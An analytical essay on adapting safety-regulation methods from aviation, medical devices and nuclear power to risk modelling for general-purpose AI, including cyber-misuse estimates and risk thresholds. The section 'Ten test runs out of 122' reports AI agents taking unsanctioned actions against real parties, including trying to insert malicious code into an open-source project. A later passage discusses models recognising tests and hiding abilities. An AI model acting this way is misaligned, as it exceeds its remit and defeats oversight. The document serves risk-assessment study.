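Simple systems are also easier to assess. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can analyse a system's reliability accurately only if they designed it to be analysed, with few interacting parts and simple relations between the parts' failures. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that a reactor protection system can in principle consist of a few lines of code with no operating system.

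### What changes when the software learns from examples

To build a machine-learned component, engineers choose a mathematical model and use example data to adjust its internal numbers until its outputs are good enough. They don't write the rules that connect an image of a runway to the answer "runway". A mistake may therefore lie in the choice of examples, and reading the code won't reveal it.

Test images give an error rate, but they can seldom show that it is low enough to satisfy an aircraft regulator. Suppose a runway detector handles 10 images a second and makes no mistakes on a million independent test images. By the rule of three, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 in a million, or about one error every ten hours. Showing fewer than one error in 100,000 hours, the limit for a major failure condition, would take about 11 billion independent images. A real system would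 compare several images before acting, so a single error might not matter. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so a million of them amount to much less than a million independent tests.

The three industries have responded by limiting what such components do and by asking for other evidence.

| Industry | Functions covered or in use | Evidence in place of a very low failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
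| Aviation | Assisting pilots or working with them under human oversight, with a model that doesn't change in service | Defined operating conditions, controlled training data, separate tests, monitoring |
| Medical devices | Specific uses, from marking suspicious scans to some diagnoses without a doctor | Measured accuracy for the intended patients, ISO 14971 risk file, approved plans for changes |
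| Nuclear | Mostly searching documents and analysing data, away from reactor safety functions | Protection that doesn't depend on the model, human checks, a documented safety case |

EASA's 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist a person or work as part of a team with one. It leaves more autonomous systems, and models that continue to learn in flight, for later. The applicant has to define the conditions in which the component will operate, including weather and lighting for a runway detector. The applicant must also show that the data cover those conditions, keep the test data separate from the training data, and check that the model still behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer. EASA calls this process learning assurance. In November 2025 it proposed rules on AI trustworthiness that follow the same approach, with comments due by February 2026.

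The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes models that stop learning before approval from those that keep learning in service, and recommends starting with low-risk uses. It sets a direction for future policy but is not a means of compliance. SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting a process standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, to cover what DO-178C does not.

Medical regulators have approved far more machine-learned components. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. In a study of 900 patients at ten clinics, it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild damage and 89.5% of those without. It missed about one case in eight, an error rate high enough to measure with a few hundred patients, so the FDA could judge the device on its performance in the study. Littlewood and Strigini's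 argument for modest targets applies well here, though an average from ten clinics may not hold for a different population.

AAMI 34971, published in 2023, also gives manufacturers guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. It keeps the standard's procedure and adds hazards to look for, such as biased data, users who trust the output too much, and models that change after sale. ISO has been preparing an international document on the same subject, ISO/TS 24971-2.

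Retraining a model would often require a new application to the FDA, but since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to have a predetermined change control plan approved along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will retrain and test the model, and assesses the risks of each change. A manufacturer could, for example, retrain its software on images from a new camera and release it without another application if the new version passed the tests in the plan. The plan wouldn't cover a version that failed those tests or one meant to detect a second disease.

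The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint principles for AI in September 2024. They advise developers to consider how much autonomy the AI has and what would happen if it failed, and to design the surrounding system so that the plant stays safe. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, staff use a generative AI system to search technical documents. They can check its answers against the documents, and the system does not operate the reactor's controls.

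### Does more rigorous development make software fail less?

Development assurance would be a good substitute for a failure rate if regulators knew how much each assurance level lowers the chance of failure. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence on this. They were astonished that users of IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, still couldn't agree on what following its recommended practices showed about a finished system. Nobody had collected figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

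A good track record supports only a limited claim. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a development method has worked in all of n projects, an assessor with no prior view should put the chance that it will work next time at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After eight successes, that is 90%. To use this figure, the assessor has to know that all eight products were reliable enough and that the next project is similar to them.

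*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposed two ways to get such figures for DO-178C. Researchers could ask certifiers to estimate how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of the errors those objectives address. Or they could count the systems in service that have never had such a failure. The paper acknowledges weaknesses in both methods, but even a rough answer would be more informative about the software than its DO-178C level is.

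Defenders of DO-178C can point to airlines' safety record. If software on large jets has run for a billion flight hours without a fatal crash caused by code that departed from its requirements, then by the rule of three the rate of such crashes is below about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for all the software on an aircraft combined. That would be impressive, but pilots, backups and flight testing also contribute to the record, so it doesn't show how much the 71 objectives achieve. A record from aircraft already in service also can't show that a new program is safe before its first flight.

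Some engineers would drop probabilities for software and ask for better development practices instead. Others have cited Littlewood and Strigini's results to defend the existing approach, arguing that nobody could demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ anyway. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between two sets of practices still means asking which one makes accidents less likely. This seems right, and it also applies to a regulator that accepts development rigour because it has no measured failure rate.

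The rigour in DO-178C also depends on written requirements. Engineers test the code against them, and the FAA expects them to be complete and correct. The MCAS software largely did what Boeing's requirements specified, but those requirements were wrong. More objectives for the code would not have corrected Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react.

The developers of a runway detector can at least specify its task and list the conditions in which it must work. The provider of a general-purpose model can't write such a specification, because users decide what to ask for and many of the uses appear only after release. The provider can state some requirements, such as refusing to help with a nerve agent, and test the model against them. But nobody can trace such a requirement to particular numbers inside the model, as a DO-178C developer traces one to lines of code, and without a complete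 set of requirements, the provider can't show that its tests cover them all. A filter outside the model that blocks certain outputs is easier to specify. Its developers could meet many of the objectives for ordinary software, unless the filter is itself a machine-learned model, as many are.

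## Building a risk model for a general-purpose AI model

The EU Code requires a provider to model the risks of its AI model even though the provider can't write a complete specification for the model. Researchers have published two detailed risk-modelling methods, both adapted from older industries. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, turns the nuclear reactor method into a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published a general paper on risk modelling, a method, and an application of that method to cyberattacks.

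Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that most published estimates of AI risk measure only what a model can do. A capability score is only one input to a risk model, just as a generator's failure rate is only one of the numbers used to calculate a reactor's core damage frequency. The harm from a model that is good at finding software flaws also depends on who gets access to it, whom they attack and how well the victims defend themselves.

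### Searching for hazards

Reactor analysts can start from the NRC's list of hazards, whereas the Code names four risks and leaves providers to find any others. In Wisakanto and colleagues' method, assessors start from the AI model itself. They go through its capabilities, specialist knowledge and affordances (what its setup allows it to do, such as running programs or using the internet) and ask what harm could follow from each. This should stop them from examining only the dangers people already talk about.

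Wisakanto and colleagues point out that risks often come from two or more capabilities working together. If an assessor lists 30 aspects of a model, there are 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so nobody can examine every combination in depth. SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calls the approach systematic but says it may produce an overwhelming choice of scenarios.

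SaferAI first classifies cyberattacks by attacker, target and type, which gives 560 combinations in its example. It then removes the implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence network, and favours attacks that have been common and that AI is likely to make easier. This leaves nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a state.

Nine scenarios are few enough to model in detail, but the selection favours familiar attacks. SaferAI accepts this because it is forecasting only the next 12 months, and it thinks entirely new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk in that time. The researchers also had to define each scenario narrowly to estimate it, so the nine don't add up to the total cyber risk from an AI model, which a provider would want to know when deciding whether to release it.

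### From a hazard to a harm

Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors trace pathways in both directions, forward from the model's capabilities and backward from harms to society, much as reactor analysts use event trees and fault trees. According to SaferAI's summary, they suggest estimating the likelihood of a scenario as

P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Assessors are asked for broad bands, each covering about a factor of ten, because there are too few data for precise figures. If an assessor puts the first of three probabilities between 10% and 100%, and the other two between 1% and 10% each, their product lies between one in 100,000 and one in 100. The bands reflect the assessor's uncertainty, but a range that wide may cover several levels on a risk scale. The assessor also has to state the period that the estimate covers.

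The workbook combines the estimates into a report card and records the evidence, assumptions and reasoning behind each estimate. A reviewer could use that record to challenge an estimate.

SaferAI estimates risk by multiplying four inputs: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. To estimate the probability of success, it divides an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker tactics. In the model, an attack succeeds only if every step does, and experts estimate the probability of each step assuming the previous one succeeded.

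SaferAI had to decide how finely to divide an attack. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and show where a defence would help most, but errors compound across them. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, the whole attack has a 35% chance, but if each has a 95% chance, the attack has a 60% chance. An expert who estimates a whole phase of an attack can also allow for routes that a detailed model would leave out. SaferAI therefore stops dividing once an expert can estimate the step.

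Murray and colleagues describe a study by Rodriguez and colleagues that estimated how much AI reduces the cost of each step in a cyberattack, focusing on steps that take at least 10% of the attacker's resources. If AI halves the cost of a step that accounts for 40% of the total, the cost of the whole attack falls by 20%. An analyst would still need to know how many more attacks the lower cost would cause.

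### Fifty groups and one AI model

The following example uses SaferAI's four inputs with invented numbers. Without AI, 50 criminal groups each attempt a certain kind of attack four times a year. One attempt in 20 succeeds and causes €2 million of damage:

50 × 4 × 0.05 × €2 million = €20 million a year.

The provider expects groups with access to its model would make six attempts a year, and 8% of these would succeed. It thinks the number of attempts could be between 4 and 10 a year, and the success rate between 6% and 15%.

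| Case | Attempts per group | Success rate | Successful attacks a year | Damage a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 4 | 5% | 10 | €20 million |
| With AI, lowest values | 4 | 6% | 12 | €24 million |
| With AI, best estimate | 6 | 8% | 24 | €48 million |
| With AI, highest values | 10 | 15% | 75 | €150 million |

The best estimate of the extra damage from AI is €28 million a year, with a possible range of €4 million to €130 million. The provider's own model would add less if the groups could get the same help elsewhere.

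To see which input matters more, the analyst can vary each in turn while holding the other at its best estimate. Varying the attempts gives a range of €32 million to €80 million, and varying the success rate gives €36 million to €90 million. The range for the success rate is slightly wider in euros, but neither input dominates, because the highest value of each is 2.5 times its lowest.

The other two inputs contribute nothing to the spread only because the analyst fixed them. Fixing an uncertain input at a single value makes the result look more certain than it is. For example, if AI help could attract up to 150 more groups, the best estimate of €48 million would become a range of €48 million to €192 million, wider than the range from either of the inputs the analyst varied.

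The highest case also requires both inputs to be at their highest at once. If each has a 5% chance of exceeding its range, the chance that both do is 0.25% when they are independent, but up to 5% when they rise together. They probably would rise together, since a more capable model would increase both the number of attempts and their success rate.

### Turning test scores into attack rates

A new AI model has no failure record to show how often attacks that use it succeed, so SaferAI asks experts what a given test score would imply about the success rate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses two benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks: Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities.

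The researchers first estimated what each input would be without AI, using police and government reports, security companies' data and past cases. These data are poor, because victims often keep attacks quiet and attackers seldom publicise failures. An outside expert then reviewed each of the nine baseline models. SaferAI tested whether such a review would catch errors by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities it sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer.

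For each input, the researchers picked five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. They asked experts to estimate the input's value for each one, supposing attackers had an AI model that could reliably solve that task but none harder. A provider can then use a new model's benchmark score to look up the estimates without asking the experts again.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached took part. They worked on only one scenario, a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized companies. Each gave up to 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, then discussed them with the others and gave a second set. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. When their answers were far from the group average, some experts showed less confidence by giving wide ranges, as one would hope, but others hardly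 did.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts. When they compared it with the human experts on the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the researchers combined all the inputs, the human estimates produced a much larger increase in risk than Claude's, in some comparisons more than ten times as large.

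The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because all five simulated experts came from the same AI model and could share its errors. The researchers suspect that the five were too similar.

The benchmarks also don't fit every input. For example, the researchers linked the size of ransom payments to Cybench because some of its tasks involve encryption, which might affect how badly a victim needs to pay. They acknowledge that both benchmarks probably have little to do with ransom size, so an expert estimating the payment has to guess how it relates to Cybench as well as how large it would be.

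### What the nine models produced

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI systems as capable as the best of October 2025 increased the estimated damage. Phishing by amateurs showed the largest relative increase. In eight scenarios, an attempt would be more likely to succeed with AI that could solve every benchmark task than with the AI of October 2025. None of the four inputs was consistently the most important.

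Estimated damage fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI of the time could mislead and hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI, and left out some of the high values that had raised the average of those estimates. Part of the apparent fall therefore came from how the researchers produced the estimates.

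The table shows how uncertain the results are for ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, again assuming AI as capable as the best available in October 2025. The figures come from 100,000 draws from the ranges given by the simulated experts.

| Input or result | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile | Highest ÷ lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of groups | 4 | 12 | 58 | 16 |
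| Attempts per group a year | 71 | 215 | 588 | 8 |
| Probability of success | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.3 million | $0.7 million | $1.8 million | 7 |
| Ransom per attack | $0.2 million | $0.6 million | $1.1 million | 6 |
| Total damage a year | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion | 199 |

The probability of success has the widest range of any input. But in a separate sensitivity analysis across all nine scenarios, the researchers found that all four inputs contributed similarly to the uncertainty in the total.

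A regulator with a limit of $500 million a year couldn't tell from this estimate whether the risk was acceptable. The human experts' estimates would be higher still. The researchers call their figures illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They see more value in comparisons, such as which step of an attack AI helps with most, and in showing experts where they disagree. These uses seem reasonable, but the unexpected falls in two scenarios are a reason for caution even with comparisons.

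The range also covers only uncertainty about average annual damage. A single very destructive attack could make one year far worse than the average, and experts find it hard to account for such extremes when estimating an average. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling them separately.

### Ten test runs out of 122

A risk model can take its numbers from test results as well as expert estimates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, obtained a count from one of its tests in the summer of 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by agents, which are AI models that carry out many steps on their own. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI recorded 19 such actions and found no evidence that they had caused real-world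 harm.

Ten out of 122 runs is 8.2%. If every run had the same probability of such behaviour and the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 4% to 15%. But AISI tested seven models, and their results differed. The table shows the runs for the two models that had affected runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI doesn't state how many Mythos 5 runs were affected, but the number follows by subtraction.

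| AI model | Affected runs | Share | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five others | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

The combined 8% depends on how many times AISI ran each of the seven, and would have been higher if more of the runs had used Mythos 5, so it is not a good estimate for any one of them.

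Even the intervals for single models are probably too narrow, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents used, and most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity. The nine affected runs therefore provide less information than nine independent runs would.

The count doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use either. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, a combination the public doesn't get. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat going beyond its remit as the only way to succeed. To estimate a frequency in ordinary use, an analyst would need to know how often people give agents comparable tasks under comparable conditions. The test doesn't support multiplying 8.2% by, for example, a million uses a year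 to predict 82,000 incidents.

The count shows that this behaviour can occur without anyone asking for it, so a model of loss of human control that left it out would now be incomplete. AISI also found the behaviour in some runs where the agent had correct instructions, so the mistake in the instructions can't be the whole explanation.

An analyst could also treat the incident as the NRC treats a near miss at a reactor. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, and the project's maintainer refused it. The analyst would need to know how often reviewers would accept such code, and that figure is missing. If they accepted it one time in 20, each such attempt would have a 5% chance of success. The analyst would still have to estimate how much damage the code would then do.

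### Where the modelling breaks down

Reactor analysts can divide a plant into parts such as pumps and valves, and combine their failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues note that nobody can divide an AI model this way, because its behaviour doesn't come from separate parts with known functions. SaferAI models the attacker's steps instead. This works for attacks that already happen, because the analyst can estimate how much AI changes each step. It fails for an attack that nobody has yet attempted, because the number of attackers without AI is zero, and multiplying zero by any increase gives zero. The analyst then has to estimate the number of new attackers directly. Loss of human control has no non-AI baseline either.

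Unlike a reactor pump, an attacker looks for the weakest safeguard and can try again after a failure. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts to bypass it, a group that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and can then tell other groups how. A test that reports only the share of attempts stopped would make the safeguard look much stronger than it is.

A higher success rate can also attract more attackers. If it drew in 25 more groups in the example above, the best estimate would rise from €48 million to €72 million a year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture this effect, so their results could be too low. They also leave out new defences, because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, and this could make their results too high.

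Providers often replace their models before an analyst could finish a new study. SaferAI's experts needed up to a month of part-time work for one scenario. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench's tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in 2025. The main reason for linking risk estimates to benchmark scores is that analysts can keep up with these changes by running only a new test for each version. But once AI models solve every task, the benchmark can't distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one, and researchers need harder tasks and new estimates. A provider can also give the same model internet access or other tools, which may open new pathways to harm without changing its score.

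Safeguards may fail together. Murray and colleagues leave safeguards out of their calculations and assume that attackers have full access to the AI model's capabilities, because determined attackers can currently get past most safeguards. They suggest that a later version could multiply the result by the probability of getting this access. Suppose the provider in the example adds two safeguards, each of which 10% of groups can bypass. How much this reduces the extra damage of €28 million a year depends on how many groups can bypass both.

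| Relation between the two safeguards | Groups that bypass both | Extra damage a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures are independent | 1% | €0.28 million |
| Half the groups are skilled and bypass each safeguard 18% of the time, the rest 2% | 1.6% | €0.46 million |
| The same trick defeats both | 10% | €2.8 million |

SaferAI's method can represent the second case by adding the attacker's skill to the model as a shared cause. Finding the third case requires something like aviation's common mode analysis. If one trick defeats both safeguards, the second safeguard adds no protection against groups that know the trick, however well each safeguard performed in its own test.

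AI models may also behave differently during tests. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that tests can reveal a capability but can't prove its absence, and that some models can recognise a test and adapt to it. In AISI's test, an agent that believed it was in a fictional exercise might have done things it would not do to real people, while one that recognised a safety test might have behaved better than it would in use. AISI's evidence on what the agents believed was mixed.

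SaferAI's cyber models partly avoid this problem because they concern people who misuse AI, and so depend mostly on what the AI model can do. (An AI model that hid its abilities would still get a misleading score.) The problem is more serious for a risk model of loss of control, which has to estimate what an agent will choose to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. If an agent behaves well in 300 independent test runs, the rule of three puts its rate of bad behaviour below 1%, with 95% confidence. But if the agent recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well in those, only 30 runs provide any information, and the limit rises to 10%. If it recognises every test, the runs provide no upper limit.

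## Sorting the requirements by their need for failure records

A provider can evaluate an AI model at length and still have no usable count of the model's failures. To find out which of the older requirements the provider could adopt anyway, one can ask whether each requirement would still constrain a modeller who had no recorded failures.

A requirement constrains a modeller if an outsider could show that she has broken it. Suppose a provider is about to release an AI model that nobody has used yet, and has to write down the steps by which a ransomware gang could use it to break into a hospital's network. A reviewer can point to a missing step. A numerical requirement, such as showing that the attack will succeed less than once in a million years, looks stricter but would constrain the provider less, because the provider could write down 10⁻⁷ per year and no reviewer could prove the figure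 right or wrong.

This is a low bar. Someone may be able to enforce a requirement that does little to prevent harm.

| Requirement | Source regime | What it does there | What it needs | Verdict for AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written pathways from hazard to harm | All three | Connects a failure to an injury, step by step | Knowledge of the system and its users | Passes |
| Documented hazard search | All three | Records what analysts looked for | A method and a starting list | Passes, but can't prove the list complete |
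| Analysis of shared causes | Reactors, aircraft | Finds one cause that defeats several safeguards | Access to the design, and people who attack it | Passes in the aviation form |
| Rigour scaled to severity | Aircraft, medical software | Concentrates work on the worst failures | A severity class that someone rechecks | Passes, if applied to scenarios |
| Listed assumptions and uncertainties | Reactors, aircraft | Lets a reviewer change them and recalculate | Careful documentation | Passes |
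| Peer review against a written standard | Reactors | Finds faults before the regulator relies on the result | A standard and qualified outsiders | Passes once a standard exists |
| Version control and update triggers | Reactors, medical devices | Keeps the risk model in line with the product | Dates and a list of relevant changes | Passes |
| Severity-only treatment | Medical devices | Stops a manufacturer dismissing a harm for lack of data | Criteria set in advance | Passes for choosing safeguards only |
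| Elicited probabilities | Reactors | Fills gaps in the data | Experts, reasons, test questions | Substitute, for steps that someone can check |
| Precursor counts | Reactors | Shows how close plants came to an accident | Event reports and a model of the remaining steps | Single cases pass, counts fail for now |
| Conservative bounds | All three | Replaces an unknown figure with a pessimistic one | A defensible worst case | Substitute, for easy decisions |
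| Component failure rates | Reactors, aircraft | Supplies the numbers for fault trees | A large, stable failure record | Fails for the AI model, may work for some attack steps |
| Numerical limits, such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or 10⁻⁴ core damage accidents a year | Reactors, aircraft | Guides approval | Failure rates and a trusted risk model | Fails as a pass mark, may help to set capability tiers |
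| Statistical proof of residual risk | Some software | Shows that failures are rare enough | Many independent, realistic trials | Fails for rare harms |

### Requirements that a reviewer can check

The Code already requires pathways, and the older regimes would add a record of what the analyst left out and why. The NRC lets an analyst leave out a hazard if a pessimistic calculation puts its contribution below one in a million per year. A provider can't make that calculation for most AI hazards, so it would need other grounds for leaving one out, for instance that the model can't perform a necessary step even with expert help, or that a worse scenario on the list already tests the same safeguards.

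Nobody can prove that a hazard list is complete, but a second team can help estimate roughly how much is missing. Suppose one team lists 30 hazards, another working separately lists 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's hazards, so it may have found about a third of all hazards. That would put the total near 75, of which the two teams together have found 45. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious hazards. Ecologists use this calculation to estimate animal populations, and it requires no failure record.

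To handle failures that share a cause, an AI provider would do better to copy aviation's method than the one used for reactors, which relies on decades of recorded events. Testers don't need failure rates to look for a single trick that defeats two safeguards together.

Peer review also works without a failure record, but reviewers with no written standard can offer only their own opinions. Under the Code, outside evaluators normally test the AI model itself, but nobody outside the company has to review the risk model.

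The Code's version control rules are fairly close to those of the older regimes. In Zacherl's copy, every update of a Model Report needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. Providers must generally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. A serious incident or near miss can also require an update, even if it involved a similar model from a competitor.

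### Severity when nobody knows the probability

Scaling rigour to severity is useful when a provider applies it to scenarios within each of the Code's four specified risks. It would do little if applied to each risk as a whole, because all four could be catastrophic and would fall in the top class. A cyberattack that defaces websites, for example, needs less analysis than one that shuts down hospitals. Touzet and colleagues report that Wisakanto and colleagues' method has six levels of harm for this purpose, from marginal to globally catastrophic. Someone then has to recheck a scenario's class whenever the AI model gains capabilities. Boeing failed to recheck MCAS's class properly when it gave the system more power.

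ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer judge a risk by severity alone when it can't estimate the probability. If an AI provider used this rule to decide whether to release a model, it would have to reject every model that could conceivably contribute to a mass-casualty attack, including weak models that have been on the market for years. It would probably ignore the rule instead. But the rule is still useful for choosing safeguards. The maker of the infusion pump added a mechanical limit without knowing how often the software would fail, and an AI provider can restrict who may use a model's biology skills without knowing how many terrorists would try to use them.

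### Bounds and near misses

Touzet and colleagues reproduce risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's six-step scale for describing uncertainty. The analyst first names the hazard, then gives a worst case, a plausible upper bound, a best estimate, a probability distribution, and finally a set of distributions that shows how far the sources disagree. An analyst can often get as far as the upper bound without any recorded failures.

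In the earlier example, 50 criminal groups with AI help each made at most 10 attacks a year, and every successful attack caused €2 million of damage. If the analyst assumes that every attack succeeds, the damage is at most €1 billion a year, and no success rate is needed. A provider whose limit was €2 billion could stop there. If its limit was €500 million, the bound would not show whether the damage stayed within it, and the provider would need either a defensible success rate or stronger safeguards. The bound still relies on someone's judgement of how many groups there are and how often they would attack.

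Near misses can also partly replace failures. A provider can study a single foiled attack to work out which safeguard stopped it, which steps remained, and what would have happened otherwise. This improves the list of pathways even if nobody can estimate the probability of the remaining steps. Counting near misses is much less useful at present, because the count depends on how many people used the model and how hard anyone looked for them.

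### Numerical limits

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper by GovAI researchers, proposes that companies and regulators set numerical limits on acceptable risk from AI. For example, a limit might be that a model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

They give several reasons for such a limit. It concerns harm to society directly, whereas a capability score is only a proxy for that harm. The same unit, such as expected deaths, can apply to cyber and biological risks, so a company can spend its safety budget where it does the most good. And a company that sets its limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

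A risk limit for AI can't be taken from other industries, whose limits vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency ranges from one in a million a year, for moving dangerous substances in the UK, to one in 100 billion a year, for certain fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Most regulators appear to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. An AI limit would also need to specify a time period. Twelve months fits the business year, but a group that wants a biological weapon may need several years to make one.

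The choice of baseline also matters. If a company counts only the risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose, five companies with equally capable models could each report almost no added risk.

Because AI risk estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk limits inform decisions without determining them. A company would use a risk model to estimate the capability level at which the risk would probably exceed the limit, set its capability tier there, and rely mainly on the tier. Exceeding a limit could also oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, instead of blocking the release. That seems a reasonable way to use an estimate with a wide range. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, can't get approval for a design that clearly misses the 10⁻⁹ target.

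Component failure rates are slightly more feasible for AI than the limits are. An AI model has no separate parts to count, but some steps of an attack happen often. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that cyber intrusions are common enough for statistics, unlike existential risks, which have no history of repeated events. Even these rates can mislead. Touzet and colleagues point out that an attacker learns from the first 100 failures, so an analyst who treats all the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance of an eventual success.

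### Whether to use probabilities at all

Touzet and colleagues want at least some AI risk estimates to be numerical. With numbers, a decision-maker can rank scenarios, see which step of an attack becomes easier with AI, and attach a level of confidence to each estimate. Someone can also check a number against later incidents and correct it, which is hard to do with a word like "moderate". Touzet and colleagues don't claim that numbers are more accurate than words, and they warn that people tend to give precise-looking figures too much weight.

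Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, object to one important use of such numbers. As Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to explain where the probability came from. They see three ways to do so:

- A forecaster can count similar events, as car insurers do. No past event resembles human extinction caused by AI.
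- She can calculate from a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know enough physics to estimate the frequency of large ones, but AI has no comparable theory.
- She can offer her own judgement and point to her past success. Such judgements vary widely. In a tournament in 2022, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 anywhere from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the experienced forecasters put it at 1% or less.

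They also show why past success wouldn't reveal whom to believe. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. She would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters disagree on only one event in 100, and her scores are only slightly worse. Showing with 95% confidence that the other forecaster is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

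This is a serious problem for any estimate of a very rare harm, including most estimates of loss of human control. It is less serious for ransomware, because thousands of past attacks can be counted. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their objection to extinction and public policy. They accept that forecasts may help companies, and they support forecasting AI milestones, which happen often enough to test the forecaster.

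Supporters of numerical estimates can also reply that refusing to estimate doesn't remove the judgement. Koessler and colleagues observe that a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it states one. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather express the judgement in plain words. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They want governments to choose policies that help across a range of risk levels, even if the risk is negligible. However, a policy mild enough to be worthwhile at negligible risk could be far too weak at high risk, which the uncertainty they describe doesn't rule out.

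Koessler and colleagues worry that companies will produce low estimates of risk so they can release their models. They suggest having different assessors evaluate different steps of a biological attack, so that nobody can control the overall estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor worry instead that forecasters will produce high estimates, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. Both worries seem justified, so readers of an estimate need to know who made it and why.

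Probability estimates are easier to defend for single steps than for whole catastrophes. If an attack has four steps, and each succeeds one time in ten once the previous step has succeeded, the whole attack succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts. Checking that total would take tens of thousands of attempts, while checking one step might take 100, if enough attackers reach it or testers can stage it. This won't help with steps that nobody has seen or can stage realistically, which include many of the steps in a loss of control.

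For such steps, Lohn suggests reporting the lack of evidence separately from the risk. He imagines a die with three hidden sides and three visible ones, of which one has a star and two are blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, and as many as four could. Lohn calls the one in six "belief" and the four in six "plausibility". A single probability, such as the one in three among the visible sides, does not show the gap between them.

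An expert who gives a 25% chance of AI catastrophe may have strong evidence for that figure, so that belief and plausibility are both 25%. Or she may have almost no evidence either way, with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. Policymakers should respond differently in the two cases, and they can tell them apart by asking how strong the evidence is for the harm and how strong it is against. The answers are still an expert's opinions, so they show how much is unknown but don't reduce it.

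### Certifying submarines without probabilities

The US Navy certifies its nuclear submarines against flooding without estimating how likely they are to sink. The Navy set up the certification programme, SUBSAFE, after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. Touzet and colleagues describe the programme, drawing mainly on the work of the safety researcher Nancy Leveson.

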